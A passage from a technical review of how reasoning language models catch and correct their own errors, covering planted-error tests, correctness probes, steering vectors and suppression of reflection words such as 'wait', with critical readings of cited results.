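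A user who sends a question with a wrong answer is implicitly asking for a reply to that answer. But when the wrong answer is already in the model's own response, an ordinary model would normally stop there. It may fail to correct the error partly out of a habit of stopping after an answer, rather than special trust in its own work. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Reasoning models are trained to keep writing after an answer, and this alone would give them more chances to correct it.

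In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the two conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activations towards the "user's error" side raised accuracy on the GPT-4.1 mistakes from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The model achieved 65.2% when the error was the user's, so the shift closed a little over a third of the gap. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to help in some other way.

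Tsui's sets contain only errors, so the high scores in the "Wait" column could mean that the word makes models use abilities they already have, or just that it makes them more likely to reject whatever came before.

### Setting hits against false alarms

Take two models that continue from both correct and altered steps. The first writes a revision marker after 60% of errors and 20% of correct steps. The second does so after 80% of errors and 50% of correct steps. If we count only the errors, the second model looks better. The measures from signal detection theory introduced earlier give a different ranking:

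| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) | c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 | −½(0.25 − 0.84) = 0.29 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | −½(0.84 + 0) = −0.42 |

The second model catches more errors but is worse at distinguishing them from correct steps. Its lower c means it writes revision markers more readily after any step. A change in training or prompting that lowers c will raise the number of errors caught, even if the model gets no better at telling errors from correct steps.

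Kou and colleagues measured both rates in OLMo-3, a family of open models, before and after reinforcement learning. Their main measure counted any of several markers, including "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "let me check", within two sentences of the cut. In the 7-billion-parameter RL-Zero model, which went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, they also counted "wait" alone. For the two Think models, the "before" measurement came after fine-tuning on reasoning traces and on preferences.

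| Model and marker | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B RL-Zero, any marker | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| 7B RL-Zero, "wait" alone | 0.77 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 7B Think, any marker | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| 32B Think, any marker | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

In the RL-Zero model, "wait" followed 47.1% of errors (hits) before training and 73.7% after. It also followed 19.9% of correct steps (false alarms) before and 25.4% after. Part of the rise in hits therefore reflects a general increase in how often the model writes the word, but hits rose much more than false alarms, so d′ rose. When all markers are counted, false alarms rose from 34.7% to 37.8%. In the Think models, reinforcement learning had a much smaller effect, and d′ fell slightly at 32 billion parameters.

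Before running the test, Kou and colleagues predicted that false alarms would rise but d′ would not, as "wait" became more of a formula and lost its connection to errors. This prediction, which is close to what the habit theory implies, was wrong. A pure habit would give a d′ near zero, and all of these models score well above that, including the RL-Zero model's base before any reinforcement learning.

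Even so, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps, because correct steps are so much more common. If 50 of 1,000 steps contained an error, then at the trained RL-Zero model's rates, "wait" would follow about 37 of those errors and about 241 of the 950 correct steps. Only 13% of its uses would follow an error, compared with 11% before training. This helps explain how reflections can be overwhelmingly confirmatory, as Kang and colleagues found, even in models that say "wait" more often after errors.

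A hit still doesn't mean the model repaired the error, since the model in the last row of the opening table could score a hit without finding it. A model that silently bypassed the error would also be counted as a miss, even though its answer was right. The results come from a single training run for each model, and all the errors are arithmetic.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The main objection to all of these tests is that the model didn't write the error. Text that contains 3³ where the model would almost certainly have written 3² is improbable, and the model may react to that improbability rather than to the mistake. The larger effect of errors of 101 in Yee and colleagues' experiment fits this idea. A natural error is usually probable text for the model that made it, so models may be worse at catching their own errors than planted-error tests suggest.

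Planted errors also usually appear in problems the model can solve, because experimenters start with correct solutions. Natural errors are concentrated in problems the model finds hard, where it may not know how to fix them. Tsui sees this as a reason to prefer planted errors, since a model could fail to correct a natural error because it lacks the knowledge or because it didn't look for the error. That makes sense for studying why models don't correct themselves, but correction rates on planted errors don't measure how often models correct themselves in practice.

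The 2026 revision of Tsui's paper includes a test on natural errors, which are mistakes that small instruction-tuned models had made and left uncorrected. The test shows each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. The table compares this with the planted errors, which were also attributed to the user.

| Errors shown as the user's | Qwen2.5-7B, right answers (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, right answers (%) |
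|---|---|---|
| Mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1 | 89.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistakes made by other language models | 57.6 | 18.1 |
| The model's own mathematics mistakes | 6.4 | 9.9 |

The drop is very large, though the problems also get harder from the first row to the last. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised the figures in the last row only to about 12%. Across all the models and subjects in this test, including factual questions, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own mistakes. Tsui takes this as a lower bound on the share of these mistakes that the model had the knowledge to catch, because it had corrected none of them in its own output. So these models do have the blind spot, but it accounts for a small share of their natural errors, and they may have been unable to catch the rest.

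These three rows involve no reasoning models, but one reasoning model allows a rough comparison between studies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation of R1 recovered from 48.9% of other models' mistakes when Tsui placed them in its output. Counts by Kang and colleagues imply that the same model repaired a net 29% of its own wrong first answers on MATH-500, whose problems are similar to Tsui's, and a net 7% on average over five benchmarks. The true gap could be smaller, because the net rate subtracts correct answers that became wrong during reflection and covers only what happened after the first answer, but its direction matches Tsui's results.

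Crude errors can also make models look worse than they are. A reasoning model is unlikely to bring up photosynthesis during an algebra problem, so its failure to recover from an inserted passage on the subject is weak evidence of how it handles a wrong sign. Such insertions are more realistic for systems that bring outside text into their reasoning. Jia and Mu give the examples of tool outputs, retrieved documents and another agent's work, any of which can contain a wrong step that the model did not write.

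The alarm test could be run on natural errors and still include the comparison with correct steps. Experimenters could collect traces that went wrong without interference, cut each one just after the first wrong step, and cut other traces after correct steps of similar difficulty. Sampling many continuations from each cut would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for text the model had written itself.

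## Error signals inside the model and attempts to use them

A model that continues past an error without writing "wait" may still represent the error internally. Its activations after a wrong step could differ from those after a right one, even if the next sentence reads the same. Several groups have found such differences, but it is much harder to show that the model uses them to correct errors.

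### Training a correctness probe

The probes in earlier sections predicted which answer was coming, whereas a correctness probe predicts whether the answer is right. To build one, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model solve 100 MATH-500 problems. They marked each trace right or wrong and saved the activations at its last token. Then they fitted this formula:

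p(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts w and b so that wrong traces score high and right ones score low. The researchers kept the layer that worked best.

AUROC, called AUC earlier, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two wrong traces score 0.9 and 0.5, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

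A probe's accuracy can be misleading when most of the answers it judges are right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and had Gemini mark the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict that mark from the activations at the end of the piece. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1, probe accuracy on MATH peaked at 79%. But about 77% of the model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always guessing "right" would have done nearly as well. A probe for the same model and benchmark had an AUROC of 0.84, which is better evidence of a signal.

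The signal doesn't carry over well between subjects. For the same model, probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH scored at least 0.80 on the other, but only 0.56 to 0.63 on logic puzzles. Yuan and colleagues found a similar drop, to an AUROC of about 0.55, when they moved probes from mathematics to common-sense science questions.

### How hidden is the signal?

*Hidden Error Awareness* reports a headline AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is not a reasoning model. For four other models, the AUROC on separate test problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The highest of these was for the study's only reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1.

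Some of the high scores may reflect reasoning that was cut off. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest score, 0.977 in cross-validation on the training problems, yet it answered only 33% of those problems correctly, compared with 53% for the 3B model. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 tokens for the reasoning. Some traces marked wrong may therefore have ended before they reached an answer, which a probe at the last token could easily detect.

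They also gave the probe only the activations from the end of the first step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words of that step. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 on wrong traces and 4.87 on right ones. They conclude that models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The text classifier worked from word frequencies, so it could not detect a wrong calculation. In one of the paper's examples, the model multiplies a farm's daily milk by 30 to get a week's supply. The probe gives this trace a high error score, but a careful reader would also catch the mistake. A fairer comparison would be between the probe and a language model that reads the text.

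Another problem with the first-step result is that the trace may not contain an error yet. The activations also carry information about the question, which the text classifier was not given, so the probe could be predicting failure from the question's difficulty.

### Error or difficulty

To test this, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. They could use only problems that had both kinds of trace. In the table, d is the difference between the average scores of right and wrong traces, in standard deviations.

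| Model | Average error score, wrong traces | Average error score, right traces | d | Problems with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 18 |

Wrong traces score higher in every row, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation for these models, but the effect is modest. If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For the 3B model, that is far below the headline figure of 0.95. A probe would probably do worse on problems with mixed outcomes anyway, because they are borderline cases, but much of the headline figure seems to come from separating hard problems from easy ones.

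The probe did not pass this test on the reasoning model. On the model's 14 mixed problems, wrong traces had slightly *lower* error scores than correct ones (d = −0.30), a difference well within chance (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of problems. They may be right, but there is still no evidence from this model that the probe detects errors rather than difficulty.

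### Four attempts to use the signal

They then tried four ways to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of correct answers in each comparison.

| Intervention | 3B, without (%) | 3B, with (%) | 7B, without (%) | 7B, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the error direction during generation | 53 | 47 to 56 | 60 | 60 to 64 |
| Pick the lowest-scoring of 12 traces, compared with a random one | 56 | 62 | 72 | 70 |
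| Ask the model to revise every answer | 60 | 57 | 70 | 67 |
| Blend in 50% of the activations from a right trace | 65 | 0 | 33 | 7 |

The first intervention, steering, subtracts a multiple of the activations' component along the direction defined by the probe's weights. A multiple of 1 removes the component, and larger multiples reverse its sign. The largest multiple, 8, gave the 7B model its best result and the 3B model its worst.

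The second attempt only uses the probe to choose among finished traces. Majority vote reached 75% for both models, clearly better than the probe, and at least one of the 12 traces was right on about 90% of problems. This attempt is another test of whether the probe can rank traces on the same problem, not of whether the signal causes anything. The probe's poor result fits the modest values of d.

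The third uses the probe to decide when to ask for a revision. Even when the experimenters asked for revisions only after answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one percentage point. Perfect error detection wouldn't have helped much, because the models could rarely repair the errors.

The fourth, activation patching, copies activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues consider this their strongest test, and the collapse to 0% is the main reason they call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". They compare it to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it. But two traces on the same problem will usually have different words at the same position. Mixing their activations disturbs everything the model represents there, including which word it is writing, so the collapse is weak evidence about the error signal itself.

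When a narrower version of the patching test subtracted only the error direction, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. All the percentages for that model would fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make the rise two problems. That is too small to establish an effect, but it hardly supports the claim that all four interventions failed.

Zhang and colleagues had more success using their probe to decide when to stop. They ended the 8B distillation's reasoning on MATH at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct reached a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19%, and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. At 0.85, the reduction was 24% and accuracy was 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness but fails to exploit it. The experiment shows that the model could stop sooner, but the model may already use this information to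 some extent, for instance by checking more when the signal is weak.

### Adding a critique direction

Subtracting an error signal is an odd way to test whether it leads a model to correct its errors, since removing the signal doesn't remove the error. If the signal makes the model check its work, the model should check less without it. A better test is to strengthen the signal and see whether the model catches more errors.

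Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how Qwen3-4B and three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 handle a planted error. They had GPT-5 write the start of a trace with one arithmetic error, then let the model continue. In one problem, a woman uses 3 eggs for breakfast and 4 for muffins. The planted step says 3 + 4 = 6, and the trace carries this through to a wrong total of $20. The model's response to the user then says 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the right total, $18. On GSM8K problems, the distillations corrected the error in the response after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it within the trace less than 6% of the time.

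Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and took their direction from it. For 1,000 training questions, they compared a run that recovered from a planted error with an ordinary run, both ending in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final response and took the mean difference:

v = mean(h with planted error − h without)

Steering adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations at one layer. Translating v into vocabulary with the logit lens gave top words that included "Wait", "wrongly" and "Nope".

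Adding v made the models somewhat better at finding mistakes in other people's solutions, and subtracting it made them worse. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, adding v raised accuracy by about 2 points and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. The effect was larger on planted errors, where Qwen3-4B got the right answer in 77% of cases without steering, nearly 90% with v added, and just over 50% with v subtracted.

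Adding v had a small and uneven effect on ordinary problems. Accuracy changed by between −1 and +7 points across four benchmarks, and the largest rise was two more problems solved out of 30. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K rose from 57.7% to 62.9%, but this gain is hard to interpret because the baseline is far below the 96% that the same model scored on GSM8K in an earlier tally in the paper.

It is also unclear whether v represents criticism, because the model may work the problem out again in its response without having detected an error. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and the distilled models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases on GSM8K. But the model could still redo the addition, because the faulty trace contains the 3 and the 4. Recovery was also high on newly written problems, which is good evidence that the models weren't recalling memorised answers.

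Another possibility is that v reflects the presence of a faulty trace. A probe trained to separate recovered runs from ordinary ones was tested on runs that had a planted error and never recovered. It would label nearly all of these as recovered if it detected only faulty traces, and almost none if it detected only self-correction. It labelled 64% to 68% as recovered, so it probably detects some of each. A second probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, separated recovered from unrecovered runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. That separation might still reflect a contradiction between the response and the trace, which only a recovered run would have.

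The two papers tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether an internal error signal can improve reasoning. Yuan and colleagues mostly weakened a direction that predicts failure, in ordinary models that had made their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues strengthened a direction associated with recovery, in reasoning models, and got their clearest gains on simple planted errors that the models were capable of fixing. Both found small effects on unaltered problems. A direct comparison would add and subtract both directions in the same model, after both natural and planted errors.

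### Tracing one check through the network

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of a working check in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another and labels each in a rigid format that shows exactly where each check happens. It writes "(not 28)" after a failed attempt and "(this works)" after 40 · 14 / 20 = 28.

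The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before the label. In most layers, the probes distinguished right attempts from wrong ones over 90% of the time. The researchers then used the probes to find individual neurons that push the model towards words such as "success" or "failed". Switching off the "success" neurons lowered the model's confidence, but it still wrote "this works".

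Near the input, they looked at attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. When an attempt was right, 33 of the model's 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the prompt. The sequence appears to go like this:

1. The model finishes an attempt and writes its result.
2. Attention heads look back at the target number in the prompt.
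3. If the result matches, their output activates the "success" neurons in later layers.
4. The model becomes more likely to write "this works" and stop.

To test this, Lee and colleagues switched off all 33 heads on 300 problems that the model had solved. The model then almost always rejected its own correct answers and kept searching. They then ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" neurons. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to cause the same behavior, and the activity of most of the "success" neurons fell sharply.

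This is a check in the full sense, because the model compares its result with its goal and what it does next depends on the comparison. But the check is narrow. The heads compare the result with the target, so if the model had miscalculated and written 28 for the wrong combination, they would presumably still detect a match. Most problems also don't state the answer in advance. The divisor question, for example, contains no 24 to compare with.

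Similar parts exist in models without this special training. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, switching off heads that look back at the target also disrupted the check, but switching off the same three heads had less effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism that was already there. In the 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1, they had to switch off hundreds of heads, and even then the model often recovered. It would reject a right answer, then write "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This "wait" came with a real correction, made through some route the experimenters hadn't blocked.

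### What sets off an unnecessary check

Countdown gives the model a target to compare its result with. For questions without a target, *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model may compare the result of its written reasoning with a quick guess it formed on reading the question, and reflect more when the two differ. For example, when asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tends to guess 2, then keeps rechecking after its reasoning correctly reaches 3.

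The researchers measured the model's initial guess by forcing it to answer before any reasoning, 64 times per question. They then split the questions by how much these guesses conflicted with the answer the model reached after reasoning. Reasoning traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with more conflict, across three models and three of the tasks. On letter counting and logic puzzles, the models took about as long to reach their first answer whether the conflict was large or small, and most of the extra text came after that answer. This counts against the explanation that the high-conflict questions were just harder.

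Two experiments on the 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 tested whether the guess causes the extra checking. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had written an answer. The text after that point became 31% to 53% shorter. Accuracy fell by less than a point on letter counting and rose on harder tasks, for example from 11 to 14 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025. But a model needs the question for most kinds of check, so deleting it might shorten the text whatever the model had guessed.

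The second experiment changed the guess itself. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 differently worded statements of the answer to each of 500 letter-counting questions, using either wrong or right answers. As a control, they fine-tuned it on statements about other questions.

| Questions and training | Average length (tokens) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess was close, trained on wrong answers | 454.9 | 83.4 |
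| Guess was close, control | 355.5 | 89.5 |
| Guess was far off, trained on right answers | 412.1 | 76.6 |
| Guess was far off, control | 600.8 | 67.0 |

Planting a wrong guess made the reasoning 28% longer, and planting a right one made it 31% shorter. This is fairly strong evidence that the guess affects how long the model reasons, at least for letter counting. But accuracy also changed, so the training may have altered the written reasoning directly, and conflict with the guess may not explain the whole effect.

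A check set off by conflict depends on what the model has worked out, so it isn't a fixed verbal habit. Conflict is a sensible warning sign, since two different answers can't both be right, but the guess is usually the wrong one. On letter counting in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 was right 99.2% of the time after reasoning, while its most common guess was right only 55.8% of the time. Nearly every conflict there is a false alarm, which would produce many checks that only confirm the answer.

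Dang and colleagues also found that when the model writes a reflection word, its attention to the question rises to more than four times the usual level. They suggest that this attention revives the guess, though a model that was properly rechecking its work would also attend to the question. Using a correctness probe like Zhang and colleagues' to stop the model early shortened the traces, but traces with more conflict were still 30% longer than the rest.

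## Suppressing, adding and steering reflection

Probes need access to a model's activations. An easier test, which needs only the output, is to forbid the words that open reflections and see whether the answers get worse. If they don't, the reflections may have had no effect on the answers, though other explanations fit the same result.

### Forbidding the words

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

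p(token) = exp(z) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Replacing a token's logit with a very large negative number makes its probability practically zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose that after the first "24" in the divisor trace, the model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5, "So" 0.3 and "But" 0.2. With "Wait" banned, "So" rises to 0.6 and "But" to 0.4.

Wang, Feng and colleagues call this method NoWait in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025). To choose the words, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and took the most frequent words. They say the list has 15 words but print 17, including revision markers such as "wait" and "hmm", words for checking such as "verify", and ordinary words such as "but", "however", "other", "now" and "any". They then banned every token that contains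 a listed word, except for accidental matches they excluded by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh").

The table gives accuracy (%) without and with the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained with reinforcement learning** | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) | not listed |
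| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−29%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) | not listed |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) | 69.2 → 63.1 (−15%) |
| **Distilled** | | | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 (−29%) | 78.7 → 73.3 (−23%) | 78.0 → 61.3 (−18%) | 59.6 → 54.8 (−16%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 (−38%) | 77.3 → 72.7 (−22%) | 74.6 → 60.0 (−15%) | 57.1 → 51.7 (−20%) |
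| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 (−44%) | 70.0 → 65.3 (−23%) | 70.0 → 56.7 (−32%) | 53.5 → 76.3 (−47%) |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 (−19%) | 39.3 → 30.7 (−34%) | 44.7 → 33.3 (−38%) | 54.1 → 42.8 (−26%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 (−10%) | 34.7 → 26.7 (−7%) | 40.0 → 31.3 (−40%) | 49.1 → 40.9 (−4%) |

The RL-trained models stayed about as accurate on the competition problems. Each AIME score covers 150 answers (30 problems, five runs), and none of these models' scores changed by more than five answers. But Qwen3-32B lost about 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or 12 of the 198 questions. The distilled models' accuracy changed little on AMC but fell 5 to 9 points on AIME 2024 and 9 to 17 on AIME 2025. The one large gain, Qwen3-4B's 76.3% on GPQA-Diamond, is probably a mistake, since it would put the smallest Qwen3 model well above the largest.

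Wang and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend more on these words because they learned to reason by copying traces that contain them. That may be right, but two things weaken the comparison. First, Kou and colleagues report that Phi-4's reasoning models also learned from traces before any reinforcement learning. Second, all three distilled Qwen3 models, oddly, scored higher on AIME 2025 than the 32B model before the ban. Long and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B at 67.7% on the same problems, with 16 runs of each. From that baseline, the ban would have lowered its score by about 8 points instead of 15.

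The image results also weaken the abstract's claim that the ban doesn't compromise "model utility". Both vision models lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks. Most of the losses were under 3 points, but Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking fell from 34.8% to 27.5% on EMMA-mini, about a fifth fewer right answers.

Banning the words is much less damaging than skipping the reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024 under the word ban and 25.3% when it had to skip its reasoning.

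### Suppressing only some of the checks

A blanket ban removes useful and useless checks alike. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell them apart in advance. They took 500 traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation and used a judge model to separate reflections that only affirm earlier text from the rest. On average, the distilled model had given the first word of the affirming reflections a lower probability than that of the others. When the researchers restarted it at those points, it often continued the solution instead of reflecting.

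So they banned "wait" only where its probability fell below a threshold. They expected a threshold of 0.3 to block affirming reflections and allow most others. The table shows averages across four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, no ban (%) | Accuracy, threshold 0.3 (%) | Length, threshold 0.3 | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 (%) | Length, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.9 | 65.2 | −6.5% | 64.2 | −18.7% |
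| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.3 | 82.8 | −4.7% | 80.2 | −17.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.2 | 89.0 | −0.6% | 87.2 | −12.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 92.2 | −2.6% | 91.2 | −9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.5 | 92.3 | −2.7% | 91.9 | −8.4% |

At 0.3 the ban is harmless but saves little. The savings reported in the paper's introduction, 8.4% to 18.7%, come from thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, where the ban also removes many instances of "wait" that the model was fairly sure of. At 0.9 all five models lost about a point of accuracy. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but five in the same direction suggest that the ban does lower accuracy. The apparent gains at 0.3 are less reliable, because accuracy varies erratically with the threshold. For example, the 7B model scores 57.1% on AIME 2024 at 0.3, 50.8% at 0.5 and 53.3% at 0.7.

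These results also help explain why scores fell under NoWait. On GPQA-Diamond, banning "wait" at the 0.9 threshold barely changed scores, which went from 67.7% to 68.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 50.9% to 51.0% for the 7B distillation. NoWait, which bans a longer list of words, had lowered the same two models' scores by 6 and 8 points. Some of that drop may come from banning "but", "however" and "other", which a model needs for comparing options as well as for second thoughts.

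One of the traces is a clear case of verbal habit. After reaching the right answer, 49, the model affirmed it repeatedly, and the probability of the opening word, "wait", rose with each round. Liu, Shen and colleagues excluded such endings from their statistics. A low threshold might keep a loop like this from starting, but it would not stop the later rounds, when "wait" has become very likely.

Long and colleagues select by the content of the check instead of the probability of a word. As an earlier section described, GPT-5 judged that 85% to 95% of rechecks in their traces found nothing. A human annotator who labelled 1,000 reflective steps came to a similar figure, 428 of 482 rechecks, or 89%. To predict which ones would be useless, they built a collection of about 10,000 past rechecks by the same model, each marked by whether it had found an error. Their system then works as follows:

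1. A small classifier notices that the model has begun to recheck something.
2. A text search finds the 30 past rechecks with the most similar working before them.
3. If more than 80% of those found nothing, the system inserts the sentence "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step."

When the system interrupted every recheck, traces became 11% to 13% shorter and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points, depending on the model. When it interrupted selectively, traces became 8% to 9% shorter and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.6 points. The abstract reports that the method saves up to 20.3%, but that figure comes from interrupting every recheck. The selective version saved at most 16.8%.

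On MATH-500, the 7B R1 distillation got 9.4% of problems wrong when left alone and 12.8% wrong when it couldn't finish any of its rechecks. So the rechecks prevented about a quarter of the errors the model would otherwise have made, even though they nearly always find nothing. With selective interruption the error rate was 10.2%, which suggests that past results help predict which rechecks matter. A firmer test would compare this with interrupting the same number of rechecks at random.

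The wording of the interruption also mattered. After a curt "No need to check", the model often restarted the check, sometimes repeatedly. The longer sentence worked better, though not always. To avoid loops, the system had to stop looking for rechecks for three steps after each interruption.

### Making the model continue

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in early 2025 in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, does the opposite and adds reflection. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the system blocks the end marker and appends "Wait", so the model continues. The researchers reported that this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30.

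Appending "Wait" gives the model more tokens to work with and also suggests that something is wrong, so a gain could come from either. One could separate the two effects by blocking the end of the reasoning in the same way but appending a neutral word such as "So", with the same number of extra tokens. If accuracy rises as much, the extra tokens explain the gain. It would also help to report separately how many wrong answers become right and how many right answers become wrong. Tsui's test of adding "Wait" could not measure the latter because its sets contained only errors.

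There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the word "Wait" helps by itself. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) forced "Wait" into a base model's output whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens. Accuracy on AIME problems fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. After reinforcement learning, the same model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response without being forced. The responses with six or more insertions may already have been going badly, but that doesn't explain the overall drop in accuracy. "Wait" evidently helps only if the model can put it in the right place and follow it with the right next step.

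### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations instead of banning or appending particular words, so it might change how readily the model reflects, regardless of which words it uses. The critique direction in the last section came from runs in which the model recovered from planted errors, but the vectors here come from ordinary traces, with each passage sorted by its apparent role.

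*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives the usual recipe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation of R1 writes a set of traces, and GPT-4o marks the sentences that backtrack. The researchers record the activations at one layer, at chosen positions in the text, and compute

v = mean(activations at backtracking sentences) − mean(activations at all sentences)

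If activations had just two numbers, with averages of (0.8, 0.3) for backtracking sentences and (0.2, 0.3) for all sentences, the difference v would be (0.6, 0). Steering adds αv to the activations, so it would change only the first number, which is the one that distinguishes backtracking. The multiplier α sets how strong the steering is. A positive α should produce more backtracking and a negative α less.

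*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) added and subtracted steering vectors in R1 distillations and compared the traces with unsteered ones. The vectors changed how often the models backtracked and how much uncertainty they expressed. This is good evidence that the models have an adjustable internal tendency to backtrack, but it doesn't show whether the extra backtracking happens where the reasoning has gone wrong.

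*SEAL* (2025) uses steering to cut reflection down. It splits traces at blank lines and sorts the pieces, called thoughts, by keyword. According to the description in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a thought that starts with "Alternatively" or mentions "another approach" counts as a transition. One that starts with "Wait" or contains "let me check" counts as a reflection, and everything else is execution. The vector is

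S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

with every activation taken at the blank line that closes a thought. During generation, the method adds αS at each blank line and nowhere else. It therefore acts at the moments when the model is about to choose its next move and leaves the calculations alone.

Part of the motivation for *SEAL* was that wrong responses contained more reflections and transitions than right ones on problems of similar difficulty. This doesn't show that reflection caused the errors, since a model may reflect more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

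Any gain in accuracy from this kind of steering may depend on the limit on output length, so that limit also needs checking. Liu, Shen and colleagues point out that *SEAL* allowed at most 10,000 tokens of output, whereas they allowed 32,000. In their tests, the unsteered 7B distillation averaged 13,782 tokens per AIME 2024 problem. Under a 10,000-token limit, a method that shortens traces will raise accuracy by letting more of them reach an answer.

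*SEAL* picks out reflections by their wording, so its vector may capture the tendency to write "Wait" and "let me check" more than the tendency to check. The planted-error test could tell these apart. If adding a backtracking vector made revision markers more common after both correct steps and errors, the model would flag more errors, but d′, which measures how well the markers separate errors from correct steps, might not rise. A vector that strengthened checking itself should raise both d′ and the share of errors the model repairs.

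### The substitution problem

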